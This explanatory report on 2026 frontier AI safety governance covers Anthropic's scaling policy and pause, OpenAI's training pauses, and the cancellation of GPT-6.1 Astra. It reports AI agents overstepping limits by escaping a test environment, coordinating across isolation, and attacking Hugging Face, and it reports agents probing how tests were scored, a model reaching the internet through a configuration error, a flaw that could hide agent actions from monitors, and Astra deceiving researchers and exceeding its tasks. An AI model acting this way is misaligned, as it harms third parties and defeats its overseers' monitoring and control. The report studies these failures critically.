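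The last reason is the most persuasive, because a company that promises to pause until it has done something impossible would have to stop for good. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weaker reason. If a developer can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, it can pause the riskiest work while it finds out, as OpenAI did with Astra.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that other people had relied on the promise. Breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments, even if making it was a mistake. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it would have had to pause. He also reports that many people now expected the company to do nothing for safety that would interfere much with its business.

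In April Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and on 30 November it did so. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model against theft. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. News reports disagree about what was paused. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

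The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to manage the present stage safely.

The delay is evidence against the most cynical prediction that thezvi reported, but weaker evidence that the old promise was unnecessary. Anthropic chose the delay's timing and length itself, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. A binding promise matters most when a company would rather not keep it, and this episode did not test that situation.

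Nolan also reports that Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days. A waiting period would give people time to find mistakes in an assessment before further work depends on the model. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to Critical, and METR took about seven weeks to review one section of a risk report, so both would have fit within a 60-day wait but not within the 14-day trial.

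### What the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

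Reducing the safeguards is good practice when eliciting a model's capabilities, but it is safe only if the model cannot escape the test environment. OpenAI was relying on its judgement that the environment would contain the model, and tests on a model too weak to escape could not have exposed an error in that judgement. A developer that reuses an old test environment for a stronger model therefore has to reassess the environment too.

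On 26 August, OpenAI and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. An assessment that tests one agent at a time could easily miss what hundreds can do together.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident therefore also casts doubt on the scores, since an agent studying the scoring may not be trying to solve the task as the testers intended.

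OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and this called OpenAI's earlier judgement about its containment into question. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's framework also had a gap, because it required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and in July the company had not classified any model as Critical. An unreleased model without that classification had now done serious damage outside the company. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named the incident and the early results for Astra as the two developments behind the company's stronger safeguards.

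### The pauses in training

OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, and to introduce monitoring and other safeguards earlier in development. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and held back its largest planned training run. The company restarted that run on 28 August.

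Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI would probably not have accepted this cost if it still believed its earlier safeguards were enough.

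The new safeguards were not enough either. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed these and cut off internet access before resuming training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing.

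That carefully limited statement does not rule out a route that is difficult to use, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. They might detect it too late, as they did in July. Eleven days is also a short time to search a large research system, though the search was more demanding than declaring the configuration error fixed.

METR and Redwood gave a further reason for caution in October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its "production safeguards", but that they had not verified this. That phrase may not cover the research systems, where both escapes began.

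OpenAI also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It changed its practice for the next model and looked for other cases in which the same mistaken assumption had caused harm, as a developer ought to do after finding a mistake.

### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

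None of these reasons concerns a capability threshold. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model, because it believed its safeguards were good enough. Such safeguards mostly stop people from misusing a model, and they help less if the model itself goes beyond its instructions while doing ordinary work. So a developer could correctly reuse GPT-6 Astra's capability assessment for its successor and still be wrong to release the successor.

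Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later, having scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. The new model is more capable, so releasing it was reasonable only if OpenAI had fixed the earlier model's tendency to exceed its instructions or could now reliably contain it. The best evidence would be how often GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 exceeded their instructions on the same tasks, which a statement that safeguards are "stronger" does not provide.

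Still, the cancellation shows that internal testing can stop a planned release. Public examples of this are rare. OpenAI gave up a flagship product for several weeks while competing hard with Anthropic.

### Who can reopen a judgement

At both companies, executives make the final decision, but the other people involved have different powers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | Experts draft the risk report, and other staff comment on it |
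| Executives | Approve or reject the recommendation | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate |
| Board | A committee oversees the decisions | Receives the report after the decision, and must approve it in one situation |
| Trust | None | Same as the board, and can also request outside review |

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if a major part of its argument is that the company's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This requirement is sensible because almost any developer could use that argument to justify almost any release. Anthropic doesn't require their approval for an ordinary finding that a model is below a threshold, so if they disagreed with one, they would have to persuade the executives to change it.

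Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company tells the board about these reports every quarter. But an executive who follows every procedure and reaches the wrong conclusion has not breached the policy. An employee who thinks a capability estimate is too low has to raise this as a comment on the draft, and the executives who receive the comments make the decision.

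Until July, every Anthropic employee with ordinary clearance could see the full risk report. The company now promises the full version to at least 200 people and a version with minimal omissions to the rest. It says some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. That is reasonable, but it means fewer people can notice when a conclusion depends on weak evidence.

If Anthropic begins using a powerful model internally between two risk reports, the next report must explain that decision and say whether it still looks reasonable in light of new information. This rule is valuable because it separates how the decision turned out from whether it was sensible at the time. Anthropic's policy does not require this retrospective judgement for public releases, although each report must assess the current risk from every public model.

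Outsiders can rarely order a developer to reopen an earlier judgement, but they often give it a reason to. Hugging Face's disclosure did so in July, and events at OpenAI then led Anthropic to search its own records. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might find such problems before a victim does.

### Downward revisions

Nearly all of the changes to estimates in 2026 were upward, partly because the models were improving and partly because a precautionary label is hard to remove. OpenAI or Anthropic would need good evidence that a model is below the threshold, and they applied the label because they lacked such evidence. By the time a slow laboratory trial provides some, the company has moved on to a stronger model. Neither company seems to have publicly withdrawn a High or ASL-3 designation because later tests showed that the model had never needed it.

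This makes it hard to know how often the precautions were unnecessary. If a developer applied ten precautionary labels and later evidence confirmed three, the other seven could be false alarms or cases that nobody followed up. Testing a few retired models properly would help tell these apart, and would be worth doing even though it would not affect any current product.

Companies have been more willing to reduce what a label requires. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 protections. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a general method of bypassing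 safeguards than from one of a few employees stealing the model.

This may be right about which route is more likely, but a thief could publish the stolen model, and then large numbers of people would have it without safeguards. Someone who reads only that Anthropic "applied ASL-3" to Opus 4 would not learn that the company had just changed what ASL-3 covered.

### Corrected or replaced

Developers mostly replace an old judgement with a new one and leave the old document unchanged. OpenAI's August statement on Astra was accurate when published, so it needed no correction. But developers may correct an old document that contains a mistake, as Anthropic did with its Claude 4 system card in the addendum for Opus 4.1. METR also expected Anthropic to correct two errors in the February risk report. In both cases, the correction depended on someone revisiting the old evidence for another purpose.

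Anthropic keeps better records of changes to its policy than of changes to its findings. It publishes marked-up comparisons for most new versions of the policy and logs the changes with brief reasons, so readers can compare the wording on biological weapons before and after May. When its safeguards change after a risk report, it will generally say so in the next report, but the earlier report carries no warning that part of its argument no longer holds. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires updated reports to the AI Office to include a log of changes.

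When a developer revises an earlier judgement, it should add a short note at the top of the old document to explain which finding changed, when, and whether the cause was new evidence, a new threshold or a mistake. It should also list the later models it cleared by comparison with the old one, because a correction does little good if decisions based on the original finding stay in place.
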